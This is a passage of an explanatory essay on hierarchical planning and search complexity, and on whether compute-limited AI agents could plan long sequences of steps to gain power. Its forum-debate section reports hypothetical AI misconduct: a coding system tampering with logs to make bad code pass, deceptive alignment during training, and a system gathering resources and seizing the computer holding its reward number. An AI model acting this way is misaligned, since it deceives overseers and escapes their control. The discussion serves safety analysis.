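# Hierarchical abstraction and long-horizon planning by limited agents, and what it means for power-seeking

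## Why long plans are hard to find

In artificial intelligence, planning means using a model of the world to work out what to do before acting. An agent that plans, whether a program, a robot or a person, can compare courses of action without suffering the consequences of the bad ones. In hierarchical planning, the agent first chooses a few large steps and works out the smaller ones later, often after it has started acting. Computer scientists have studied this method since the 1970s, and psychologists use it to explain how people manage long tasks. It is also relevant to a dispute in AI safety about whether systems with limited computing resources could plan a long series of steps to gain power.

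*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone in an office in Cambridge who craves an ice cream that only one shop, in Lugo, Spain, makes. Most people say that they would look up a flight, then order a taxi to the airport, then walk to where the taxi picks them up. Nobody starts by planning when to contract the left quadriceps, although the journey consists of muscle contractions. No agent could plan the trip muscle by muscle, because there are too many possible sequences of contractions to consider.

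### The cost of blind search

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. A primitive action is the smallest step the agent can choose, and it takes the agent from one state to another. A goal is any state the agent wants to reach. Two numbers determine the size of the problem. The branching factor, $b$, is the average number of actions available at each point (about 35 in chess, about 250 in Go). The plan length, $d$, is the number of primitive actions between the start and the goal.

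A blind search has no information about which actions are promising. Breadth-first search, the textbook example, tries each action alone, then every sequence of two, then every sequence of three, until it reaches the goal. If there are $b$ actions available at each step and the goal is $d$ steps away, the search tries $b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$ sequences in the worst case, when the goal turns up last, according to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The last term dominates the sum, so the total is usually shortened to $b^d$.

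With $b = 10$ and $d = 27$, there are $10^{27}$ sequences of full length. A computer that checks a billion of them a second would take $10^{18}$ seconds, or about 32 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. The same computer could check all the sequences of nine actions in one second, those of twelve in about 17 minutes, those of fifteen in twelve days, and those of eighteen in 32 years. Better hardware helps very little, because a machine ten times as fast can search only one action further in the same time.

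The figure $b^d$ counts sequences, and many sequences may lead to the same state. On a street grid, walking one block north and then one block east ends at the same corner as walking east and then north. A search that records the states it has reached need not explore any of them twice, so its computation grows with the number of states rather than the number of sequences. This helps in a small maze, but it helps less in the wider world, where there are far more states. Tomov and colleagues estimate that the places one person might need to plan a route between could number in the billions, and location is only one part of a person's situation.

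### Chance, reward and the horizon

So far, every action has had only one possible outcome, and the goal has been all or nothing. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, uses a more general description called the Markov decision process. *On the necessity of abstraction* (Konidaris, 2019) lists its five parts, starting with a set of states and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each state after taking a given action in a given state. A reward function assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor, written $\gamma$ (gamma), sets how much the agent prefers reward now to reward later. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

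When outcomes depend on chance, a fixed list of actions may not be the best kind of plan. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two moves, each up or down. Starting with down earns 20, whatever the second move is. Starting with up leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, moving up again earns 30 and moving down earns nothing; in the other, these rewards are swapped. An agent that must choose both moves in advance can expect only 15 from starting with up, so it starts with down and earns 20. If it can see which state it has reached before choosing its second move, it can start with up and earn 30 every time. This is why the solution to a Markov decision process is a policy, a rule that gives an action (or the probability of each action) for every state the agent might reach.

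The discount factor usually lies between zero and one, and it multiplies the value of a reward once for every step of delay. If $r_1, r_2, r_3$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, in Murphy's figures, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. Murphy also interprets discounting as a risk of ending, where the agent behaves as if there were a chance of $1-\gamma$ that everything ends at the next step. An agent facing that risk lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, or 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. This average is the effective horizon, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers it as a rule of thumb for how many steps count. Rewards keep losing value gradually past the horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$,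 a reward 100 steps away still keeps 37% of its value, and it takes about 500 steps for less than 1% to remain.

A horizon that seems long in steps can be short in time. Murphy notes that if each step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to a horizon of two seconds. At that rate, an agent would need a discount factor of about 0.999999997 to have an effective horizon of a year.

The discount factor describes how much an agent values later rewards, but the agent's ability to plan for them is limited by the computation that search requires. An agent may care a great deal about a reward a year away and have no way to find a route to it. Lengthening the horizon tends to make the search harder. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) reviews this difficulty for problems with chance outcomes. If there are few enough states to list, exact methods solve the problem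 in time that grows polynomially (as a fixed power of the problem's size). If there are too many, the planner can sample possible futures from a simulator. The computation needed for sparse sampling, the classic method of this kind, does not depend on the number of dimensions in the state, but it grows exponentially with the effective horizon. When the simulator is a black box, no method can avoid this growth in the worst case.

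The computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the horizon in the worst case, but not in every case. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman's algorithm draws one common pool of future states and evaluates many candidate actions against it, whereas a search tree would grow separate branches for each action. They prove that the computation then grows only polynomially with the horizon, under several conditions. The main one is overlap, which means roughly that the pool must cover the states that the different actions lead to. The exponential growth therefore applies to search without helpful structure, and most work on planning consists of finding structure to exploit.

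### Ways to cope with a large search

A limited planner is an agent that can examine only a small share of the possible plans before it must act. Every agent is limited in this way when the problem is long enough. In a whole day, the computer in the example above would get through about one in twelve trillion of the sequences. People run out of working memory long before that, because it holds only a few items at a time. In *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, Botvinick and Weinstein (2014) imitated this weakness by giving simulated planners a one-in-ten chance of losing their place at every step of an imagined plan. At that rate, a planner would reach the end of a 27-step plan about 6% of the time.

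One remedy is to guess better which actions to try. The guess may come from a heuristic, which is a rule of thumb for how promising a state looks, or from a policy that the agent has learned. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, concentrates its search on likely moves proposed by a neural network. Suppose that such guesses cut the ten actions of the example to three worth considering. The computer then has $3^{27}$ sequences to search, about 7.6 trillion, and finishes in a little over two hours instead of 32 billion years. But the number of sequences still grows exponentially with plan length, so a plan of 54 actions, twice as long, would take 1.8 billion years to find unless the guesses improved too.

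The planner can also look fewer steps ahead. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) analyses planners that consider only the next $W$ actions. If looking $W$ actions ahead is enough to choose well throughout a task of $T$ steps, with $A$ actions to choose from at each, then some learning algorithm needs at most $T^2A^W$ samples of experience. For 27 steps, ten actions and a window of six, that is about 730 million samples, far fewer than the $10^{27}$ possible action sequences. But a short window is enough only where actions that are good in the long run already look good within a few steps, which isn't true of a plan whose early steps bring no visible progress. AlphaZero reduces this problem with a second output of its network, an estimate of who will win from a given position. As Murphy explains, the search uses this estimate where playing out the rest of the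 game would take too much computation. The estimate therefore controls the depth of the search, while the proposed moves control its breadth.

The planner can also take larger steps. In Botvinick and Weinstein's example, an agent that could otherwise only "press the *a* key" or "click the mouse button" might also choose to "log in to email account", a skill made up of many such actions. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that a plan of hundreds of primitive actions may then reduce to a handful of decisions. Because plan length is the exponent in $b^d$, this can make the search very much smaller. This approach is called hierarchical abstraction, and it is the subject of what follows. It can be combined with good guesses and short windows. For example, an agent choosing among large steps still gains from knowing which to try first.

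### Abstracting over situations and over actions

In planning, abstraction means deliberately ignoring detail. It comes in two kinds that are easy to confuse. State abstraction treats several situations as one. *The value of abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) describes a hiker who wants to get back to a camp on the east bank of a river and thinks of herself as being "west of the river". That phrase covers thousands of exact positions, but the differences between them do not matter to her decision to cross. Action abstraction treats several actions as one. For example, "log in to email account" is an abstract step, a single unit in a high-level plan that stands for many primitive actions. Filling in those actions is called refinement.

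Neither kind of abstraction can replace the other. If the hiker knew only "west" and "east" but still had to choose every movement of each leg, she would have fewer situations to think about but just as many choices to make. If she could treat "cross the river" as a single step but had no notion of "west", her plan would be short but could start from an enormous number of positions. The two kinds must also fit each other. Konidaris warns that it is easy to group states in a way that no workable set of larger actions can serve, because an abstract action has to succeed in the real environment, while a grouping of states doesn't have to pass that test.

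People often do the abstracting before the machine starts planning. AlphaZero has a hard search to perform, but it is given the chessboard as an eight-by-eight grid of pieces, together with the legal moves. Konidaris contrasts it with a robot that has a camera and motorised joints. The robot would have to recognise the same position from any angle, in any light and with any chess set before it could start choosing a move.

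### Finding a plan, predicting its outcome and carrying it out

In *Planning Agents*, Pollock distinguishes planning, by which an agent selects its actions, from plan execution, by which it performs them. To plan, an agent has to find a candidate plan among the many possible ones and predict where that plan would lead. These two parts are hard to tell apart in a flat search, which builds each sequence of actions by predicting the result of one action after another.

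Abstract steps can reduce the number of choices a planner makes without reducing the number of actions it must simulate. Botvinick and Weinstein describe a route of seven primitive actions, with the first four grouped into one abstract step and the last three into another. The planner now makes two choices instead of seven, so finding the route is easier. But if its model of the world covers only primitive actions, it must still simulate all seven to learn where the route ends. To avoid this, it needs a model that predicts how each abstract step as a whole is likely to end, how long it will take, and how much reward it will bring on the way. Their example is buying cinema tickets online, with a 95% chance of getting the tickets, a 3% chance that the showing has sold out, and a 2% chance that the website hangs.

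Such coarse predictions are sometimes possible where fine ones are not. A chess player may judge her chances of beating an opponent quite accurately without being able to foresee the opponent's moves. Errors build up when an agent predicts a long chain of small steps. Klissarov and colleagues note that larger steps reduce this buildup, because the agent applies its model fewer times over the same stretch. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which planners used a model learned from limited data. The planners did best with an intermediate discount factor. Beyond that point, a longer horizon made their choices worse, though the best discount factor rose as the model learned from more data. More computing power would not have fixed this, because the problem was in the model's predictions rather than the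 search.

Tomov and colleagues note that a hierarchical planner can work out the first few actions quickly and leave the rest until it needs them, but that carrying out the whole plan still takes just as long. Someone who chooses "buy tickets online" still has to find the page, pick the seats and type in a card number, and may only discover during these steps that the website hangs.

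## The argument that limited planners cannot plan their way to power

In AI safety, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money, computers, allies and freedom from interference all add to it. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, including power, are useful for very many final goals. A system built to cure a disease and a system built to sell shoes would both do better with more money, and both would fail if someone switched them off. If the thesis is right, an AI system could have a reason to seek power even if nobody gave it that goal. Philosophers including David Thorstad, Christian Tarsney and Joe Carlsmith have debated how much danger the thesis implies.

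Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known theorems on the subject in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They studied how optimal policies, which maximize expected reward, behave in a Markov decision process under many different reward functions. Suppose an agent's first action leads either to one final outcome or to a junction from which it can reach any of nine others. If the ten outcomes get their rewards at random, the best one lies beyond the junction nine times out of ten. Under most reward functions, a patient agent with an optimal policy therefore goes to the junction, where it has more power. The theorems extend this reasoning to larger environments with certain symmetries.

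They concern the best action, however, and not how an agent would find it. With ten outcomes to compare, finding it is easy. In a large environment, working out the optimal policy can take far more computation than a limited planner has, so the theorems do not tell us how such a planner will behave. That leaves room for the barrier argument:

1. Gaining a large amount of power takes a long sequence of coordinated actions.
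2. To find such a sequence, an agent must search through sequences of primitive actions, and the number of these grows exponentially with plan length.
3. A limited planner cannot afford a search that large.
4. Therefore, a limited planner will not plan its way to power.

The first premise is about large gains in power. An agent can gain some power in a single step, for example by coming across a password in a file, but taking over the world would take many. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman suggest that it might mean setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without anyone noticing.

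One could argue that plans like these are out of reach because there are too many sequences to search, or because nobody can predict where a long plan will lead, however many plans they search. The second argument replaces premise 2 with a claim about prediction, and it supports a weaker conclusion.

### The search version

Computer scientists often study how hard planning is by using a simplified form of it called propositional planning, in which a state is a list of facts that are each true or false. Every action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it changes. The goal is a list of facts to bring about. A problem with $v$ facts has $2^v$ possible states, so a description that fits on one page can define more states than any computer could list. Sometimes even the shortest plan is exponentially long. If the facts are the digits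 of a binary counter, and the agent can only count up by one, getting from all zeros to all ones takes $2^v - 1$ actions, which is about a billion for 30 digits.

In 1994 Tom Bylander worked out how hard planning is under many restrictions on preconditions and effects. Bäckström and Jonsson note in *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* that planning without restrictions is PSPACE-complete, and so are the problems of finding the shortest plan and the plan with the lowest total action cost. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that a fast method for planning would also give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists take this as strong evidence that no method can solve all planning problems quickly.

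Bäckström and Jonsson studied how much time planning takes, which can't be determined from the fact that it is PSPACE-complete. A simple analysis gives an upper limit of roughly $4^v$ units of computation for a problem with $v$ facts. They lowered this to roughly $2^v$ for most kinds of problem that arise naturally. They also showed that, for many kinds, no method can do much better in the worst case if a conjecture called the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Each extra fact would then roughly double the worst-case time. At a billion units a second, a problem with 30 facts would take about a second, and one with 100 facts would take about 40 trillion years.

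The count of $b^d$ sequences applies only to blind search, and a better method might not need to examine that many. The hardness results apply to every method, including hierarchical ones, but only to the worst problems of each size. Bäckström and Jonsson point to restricted kinds of planning that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Premise 2 therefore needs evidence, beyond complexity theory, that gaining power in the real world resembles the hard cases rather than the easy ones.

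The writer Ramez Naam applied complexity to a related question, whether an AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left humanity behind. The essayist Gwern quotes and answers him in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam argues that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they could in the 1950s, but modelling molecules is still hard. Naam calculates that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, a system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The 70% seems to come from the square root of two, about 1.4, which is 70% of two. In a follow-up post, he argued that self-improvement would level off if the difficulty grew at almost any rate faster than linear.

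Gwern finds this model hard to make sense of, since a system could produce a successor 100% as intelligent by copying itself, with almost no effort. The levelling off also depends on giving the system a fixed amount of computation for each improvement. If it can acquire more computers, it can supply the increasing computation that improvements require. This second point matters more for the barrier argument, because an agent seeking power would try to get computers, among other things.

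### From the worst case to the usual case

Gwern sees a more general argument behind Naam's posts and disputes every step of it. The argument is that most tasks that matter belong to hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. The agent therefore earns only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run.

The first objection is that worst cases can be rare. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is a standard hard problem, yet researchers have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. Gwern quotes similar successes in planning, which Jussi Rintanen published in 2012, for a program that translates planning problems into logical formulas and looks for a way to make them true. The program found a plan 85 time steps long for an airport problem with 13,840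 possible actions. A blind search that tried one action per step would face about $10^{352}$ sequences. In another problem, with 989,250 actions and 5,185 state variables, the program found a plan of 20 steps in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

These successes show that planners can find a plan even when the number of possible action sequences is huge. But they are limited evidence about gaining power, because both problems came from planning competitions. Competitions give the planner a complete and correct list of actions and their effects, which an agent trying to win an election does not have.

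An agent can also settle for less than the best plan. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Gwern observes that closing the last fraction of a percentage point can take an enormous amount of computation. An agent seeking power would rarely need to do this, because it only needs a plan that works. The objection is somewhat weaker when so few plans succeed that the agent has trouble finding even one.

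Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality, which can make one program thousands of times faster than another. A speed-up extends the search further when the agent already guesses well. With a thousandfold speed-up, a blind search with ten choices at each step can plan only three more actions ahead, but a search can plan about 72 more if good guesses have reduced the effective branching factor to 1.1.

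Gwern also argues that an agent can often change the problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a person, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its location. An agent seeking power could similarly choose plans that are easy to work out. For example, it might pay for a dependable service so that it doesn't have to predict how a hundred strangers will behave.

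The last objection is that small advantages add up. Gwern compares the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94% of single games, but about 99.8% of five-game matches. Limited planners can also gain power, as the people who built empires did. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who remarks that robots would not need to solve every hard problem efficiently to defeat humanity. They would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours.

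### The prediction version

Barak and Edelman expect AI systems to surpass people in many technical and creative fields, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone may build a system that plans over years. They doubt that such a system would have a decisive advantage, because its opponents would be people with their own AI systems, built for short-term goals. This argument does not depend on the size of the search. A goal is short-term, in their sense, if others can judge the result on its own merits, as with software or a bridge design. Maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

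The argument relies on chaos. In a system with many interacting people, small differences grow, so predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. Past some horizon, an elaborate model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. In weather forecasting, for example, heavy computation improves forecasts over days to weeks, but further ahead the forecast falls back towards the average for the season. Extra intelligence therefore helps most at middle distances, where prediction is difficult but still possible, and gives no real advantage at long distances, where every planner is guessing.

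They add that long horizons make training harder. A reinforcement learning system may receive a reward only at the end of an attempt. If each action carries a 5% risk of a dead end, only about 0.6% of attempts last for 100 actions, so the system rarely gets any signal to learn from. The share of useful attempts shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. This resembles blind search, except that the difficulty arises during training rather than when the agent plans.

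Barak and Edelman compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and explains how each would improve something that people can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human leaders would then decide. The AI chief executive chooses a whole long-term strategy that has no short explanation and shows no measurable progress along the way. A company would have to follow it blindly for years before seeing any benefit. A chess program's queen sacrifice can be like this, when the only justification is an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in the real world, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust one.

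Their statistical evidence comes from the tests that Swedish men took on entering the army, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to the men's later occupations. The table gives average cognitive scores, relative to the population average, and yearly earnings.

| Occupation | Score (standard deviations above average) | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
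| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. But leaders score lower than doctors, even though the heads of large companies earn three times as much.

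The table is weak support for such a large claim. Scores rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85, which suggests that ability does matter more in bigger jobs. Selecting for other qualities also lowers the average score. Suppose companies chose the top one person in a thousand on the sum of four independent and equally important qualities. Those chosen would average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean on each, well short of three. That is still twice the 0.85 found at the largest Swedish companies, so selection for other qualities may not fully explain the low scores. But differences among people provide little evidence about a system far outside the human range. Edelman agreed on the forum LessWrong, where he comments as benedelman, that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article". He added that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term strategy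 is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty.

### Growing resources and long-term aims

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied on the same forum that the argument misapplies chaos theory. A chaotic system's starting point stops being useful for predicting its later state when the system moves within fixed bounds, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have no bound that matters on the relevant timescale, and both have grown for a long time without settling around an average. An agent that gains resources now may therefore still have an advantage decades later, even if it cannot foresee any of the events in between.

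Barak answered that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple model captures about as well as anything can, and a chaotic part, which over long periods is only noise. Even if this is true, it does little to answer the worry about power. "Acquire resources and keep your options open" is a simple strategy, and instrumental convergence implies that it serves most goals. An agent could follow it without the intricate plotting that Barak and Edelman think useless. Their argument does challenge the idea that such an agent would outdo people who follow the same strategy with good tools.

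Kosoy also suggested how a planner might cope with the noise. Processes run on many timescales, and the slow ones set the conditions for the fast ones. A planner can first decide what it needs from the slow processes, then work backwards to the fast ones. This applies hierarchical planning to prediction as well as to search.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned whether short-term training would produce systems with only short-term aims. He imagined a company that trains a coding system on how well its software performs in the first hour after release. This training rewards good code, but it also rewards tampering with the logs to make bad code look good. If the company discovers the tampering weeks later and trains the system against it, the system may learn to be honest. Or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that someone will eventually catch, in which case it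 has begun to care about what happens weeks ahead. Edelman asked whether this was the same scenario as Christiano's earlier *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which describes failure despite competent precautions. Edelman mainly objected that companies would have to ignore a problem that hurt them, since the tampering would sometimes slip through and cause visible damage.

Christiano's second route is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to serve some other aim. A system that acquired a long-term goal would have a reason to score well, because otherwise training might change the goal. Good scores would then not distinguish it from a system that aims only to do the task. He guessed that there was a 25% chance of this becoming a serious problem that resisted simple fixes, and said it could arise even in a system worse than people at long-horizon reasoning.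 Edelman called the scenario speculative but plausible. He thought it would have to happen very consistently to undermine the essay's claim that powerful systems without long-term goals will be available.

Both routes concern a system's goals and do not, on their own, show that it could find or carry out a long plan. Another commenter, Sam Marks, came closer to addressing ability in an exchange in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*. He described a system that learns to write business plans by imitating human-written ones. It is trained only to predict the next word, so its training signal does not weaken as the plans get longer, yet it might write long-term plans as good as an expert's. The system also has a flawed short-term goal, to lower a number stored in a computer's memory. Without ever plotting to take control, it may gather resources in the course of its work and one day find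 that it can seize the computer and change the number directly.

The example shows two gaps in the barrier argument. An agent can use a plan that took people years to discover, and it can gain power without having planned to. Edelman doubted the second gap, asking whether a system that predicts the future well enough to write good plans would also foresee the opportunity to gain power and plan for it.

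Barak (2026), in *State of AI safety*, reported that AI capabilities were still improving exponentially and that models could now monitor other models. The 2022 essay had recommended short-horizon systems for such monitoring. The essay also predicted large gains on short-term work, so rapid progress does not refute it. A better test is whether the advantage of AI systems over people shrinks as tasks get longer.

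### The premise about primitive actions

According to premise 2 of the barrier argument, the size of the search depends on the number of primitive actions in the plan. This is true only if the agent searches over primitive actions. A founder who wants to build a large company instead compares a few ways to raise money and a few markets to enter.

Suppose her plan will take 1,000 primitive actions, with ten available at each point. A blind search would have to examine $10^{1000}$ sequences. If she can treat the same plan as six abstract steps with ten options each, there are only a million combinations. Gaining power still takes a long sequence of actions, and she still cannot search $10^{1000}$ sequences, so premises 1 and 3 remain true. Premise 2 fails if she has abstract steps she can rely on and can fill in the details of each one without reconsidering the others.

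## How an abstraction hierarchy shrinks the search

Computer scientists have calculated how much search a planner like the founder avoids by working in abstract steps, and under what conditions it avoids none. Their results apply to classical planning, in which nothing happens by chance and the agent knows exactly what every action does.

### Planning with the details left out

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had used abstraction in a problem-solving program by 1959. Much of the later research builds on ABSTRIPS, a planner that Earl Sacerdoti described in 1974. It made plans for a robot that moves boxes between rooms, opening and closing doors on the way.

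ABSTRIPS first ranks the preconditions of the robot's actions by how hard they are to achieve. The robot cannot change which rooms a door connects, so such facts rank highest. Getting a box into a particular room can take a long plan, so facts about which room something is in come next. Most facts about whether doors are open rank lower, and many facts about what the robot is next to rank lower still. The user supplies a rough ordering, and ABSTRIPS then checks each precondition by looking for a short plan that would achieve it once the more important ones hold. If it finds one, it treats the precondition as a detail.

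Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, give a small example of how a planner refines an abstract plan. A robot has to get from one room to another through a door that starts closed and must be closed again at the end. At the upper level the planner ignores whether doors are open, so its whole plan is "go to the other room". At the lower level the planner has to account for doors, and the plan no longer works because the robot cannot go through a closed one. The planner therefore keeps the original step and inserts "open the door" before it and "close the door" after it. With more levels, the planner repeats this process, using the plan from each level as a skeleton for the one below.

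Leaving out preconditions never rules out a solution. Removing the details from a working plan leaves an abstract plan that works at the level above. A planner that searches through every abstract plan will therefore find a solution if one exists, but it may have to try a great many first.

### The size of the saving

Let $g$ be the gap length, the number of steps it takes to fill one gap, and let $L$ be the number of levels. At the top level there is a single gap, between the start and the goal. A blind search for the $g$ abstract steps that fill it tries about $b^g$ sequences. Each of those steps then leaves a gap at the next level down, so the planner does $g$ searches of the same size. At the level below that it does $g^2$ of them. After $L$ levels the plan has $d = g^L$ primitive actions, and the total work is

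$$b^g\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{L-1}) = b^g\,\frac{d-1}{g-1}.$$

A planner with three levels, ten choices at each point and three steps per gap tries 1,000 sequences at the top level, 3,000 at the middle and 9,000 at the bottom. It finds a plan of 27 actions after trying 13,000 sequences, while a blind search over primitive actions would face $10^{27}$. A computer that checks a billion sequences a second would finish the hierarchical search in 13 microseconds. Adding a fourth level extends the plan to 81 actions and raises the total to 40,000 sequences.

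The plan length $d$ is no longer an exponent in this formula, and the work grows in proportion to $d$ as long as $b$ and $g$ stay the same. Montgomery and Durfee (*Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, 1993) credit this reduction from exponential to linear search to Richard Korf in 1987 and Craig Knoblock in 1991. Korf derived it for stored sequences of actions, which leave gaps only at the two ends of the plan. Knoblock (*Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, 1991) derived a linear amount of search for hierarchical planning and set out assumptions that guarantee it. Montgomery and Durfee add that several agents working at once can reduce the search to a logarithmic function of plan length. In the example, nine agents could fill the nine gaps of the lowest level at the same time, so each level would take only as long as one gap. Planning would then take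 as long as trying 3,000 sequences one after another, although the agents would still try all 13,000 between them.

"Linear" here means linear in the length of the plan, which may itself be enormous. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a disk on a smaller one. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* (Knoblock, 1990) describes an algorithm that automatically finds a hierarchy for this puzzle and reduces the search from exponential to linear. But the shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk still roughly doubles the length of the plan and therefore the search work.

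The number of levels must also increase with the length of the plan. This is easy in the Tower of Hanoi, where each disk can have its own level, but Bacchus and Yang point out that in many other problems the number of levels is roughly fixed, so longer plans have longer gaps. With three levels, a plan of 1,000 actions has gaps of ten steps and would take the same computer about 18 minutes to find, while a plan of 8,000 actions has gaps of 20 steps and would take over a million years. Three levels help a great deal by reducing the exponent from $d$ to the cube root of $d$, but the growth is still exponential. A limited planner with very distant goals would need a deep hierarchy, and three or four layers of management would not be enough if each layer had to search blindly.

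### Building the hierarchy automatically

ABSTRIPS needs help from its user, and it assumes that the robot can achieve each precondition without disturbing the others. Knoblock's *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* presents ALPINE, a program that builds hierarchies from the problem description alone. These hierarchies have a property called ordered monotonicity, meaning that filling in details never changes a fact that the planner has already settled at a higher level. To ensure this, ALPINE puts all the effects of an action on one level, and puts any precondition that the agent can change on the same level or a lower one. It doesn't check whether the details can be filled in.

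The hierarchy depends on the problem. If the robot only has to move boxes, doors are a detail, because it can open them as it goes. If one of the goals is to close a particular door, the robot has to finish on the correct side of it, so ALPINE puts the robot's position and the state of the doors on the same level.

Knoblock tested the hierarchies with a planner called PRODIGY. In one problem from a simulated machine shop, it had to plan the drilling, shaping and painting of one part and the smoothing of another. With ALPINE's hierarchy, PRODIGY chose and ordered the operations before assigning them to machines and times. This cut the search from 5,150 nodes (the points the planner examined) to 39, and from 164.7 seconds to 7.0. That case was unusually good. Across all 186 solvable machine-shop problems in the test, ALPINE gave no statistically significant advantage in time, because on easy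 problems a hierarchy doesn't save enough time to make up for building and using it. The advantage was significant for problems whose solutions averaged ten steps or more, which fits the formula's prediction that the saving grows with the length of the plan.

Knoblock also gave PRODIGY the hierarchy that ABSTRIPS would have used. These are his results for one problem, in which the robot had to deliver two boxes, close two doors and end up in a particular room:

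| Planner | Time (seconds) | Nodes searched | Steps in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODIGY alone | 14.5 | 259 | 25 |
| With ALPINE's hierarchy | 10.2 | 114 | 19 |
| With ABSTRIPS's hierarchy | 83.0 | 1,631 | 19 |

The ABSTRIPS hierarchy led PRODIGY to close a door and then send the robot through it, because at that level the planner ignored whether the door was open. One level down, it had to reopen the door, undoing a goal it had already achieved. Over 197 solvable problems of this kind, PRODIGY was significantly slower with the ABSTRIPS hierarchy than with no hierarchy. ALPINE's hierarchy made no significant difference to the time, but on the hardest problems PRODIGY's plans were about 50% longer without that hierarchy. Knoblock says the comparison is not completely fair to ABSTRIPS, because its hierarchies were meant for a planner that searches in a different order and would probably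 have lost less time on such mistakes.

### Long gaps and gaps that interact

The linear formula relies on every gap being short. If a single gap at the bottom of the three-level example needs six steps instead of three, filling it takes a million sequences instead of a thousand, and the total rises from 13,000 to just over a million. If one gap is as long as the whole plan, the hierarchy saves nothing. In route-finding on maps, an abstract state is a region. Sturtevant and Jansen found in *An Analysis of Map-Based Abstraction and Refinement* that the size and diameter of the regions predict how much work the planner does. The path through a region with a large diameter can be long.

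The planner must also be able to fill each gap without reopening the others. Suppose the founder plans to raise money and then choose a product. If the only investors she can find will back just one kind of product, she has to make both decisions together. In Bacchus and Yang's analysis, two interacting gaps of three steps each can take as much work to fill as one gap of six, because each way of filling the first may rule out a different set of ways to fill the second. If all nine gaps at the bottom of the example interact, the planner must again search for all 27 actions at once, among $10^{27}$ sequences.

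This weakens the reply to the barrier argument when the plan is to gain power. Raising money, winning allies and avoiding notice affect one another, since the people who provide money then take an interest in how the agent spends it. Gaps can interact a little without ruining the hierarchy, but each additional gap that the planner has to fill jointly with others multiplies the work by another $b^g$. The agent would need to find steps that do not affect the rest of its plan, or keep enough money and time in reserve that a setback in one step does not disrupt the next.

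### When an abstract plan cannot be refined

A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the problem is solvable, the planner can refine every abstract plan into a working detailed plan. A planner with such a hierarchy never has to discard an abstract plan and look for another. Bacchus and Yang count only refinements that keep the abstract plan as a skeleton and add steps only to handle the restored details. Without this restriction, a planner could "refine" any abstract plan for a solvable problem by throwing it away and starting again from primitive actions, so the abstract plan would save it no work.

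The order of the levels can determine whether a hierarchy has this property, as a Tower of Hanoi with two disks shows. Both disks start on peg A, with the small one on top of the big one, and must end on peg C.

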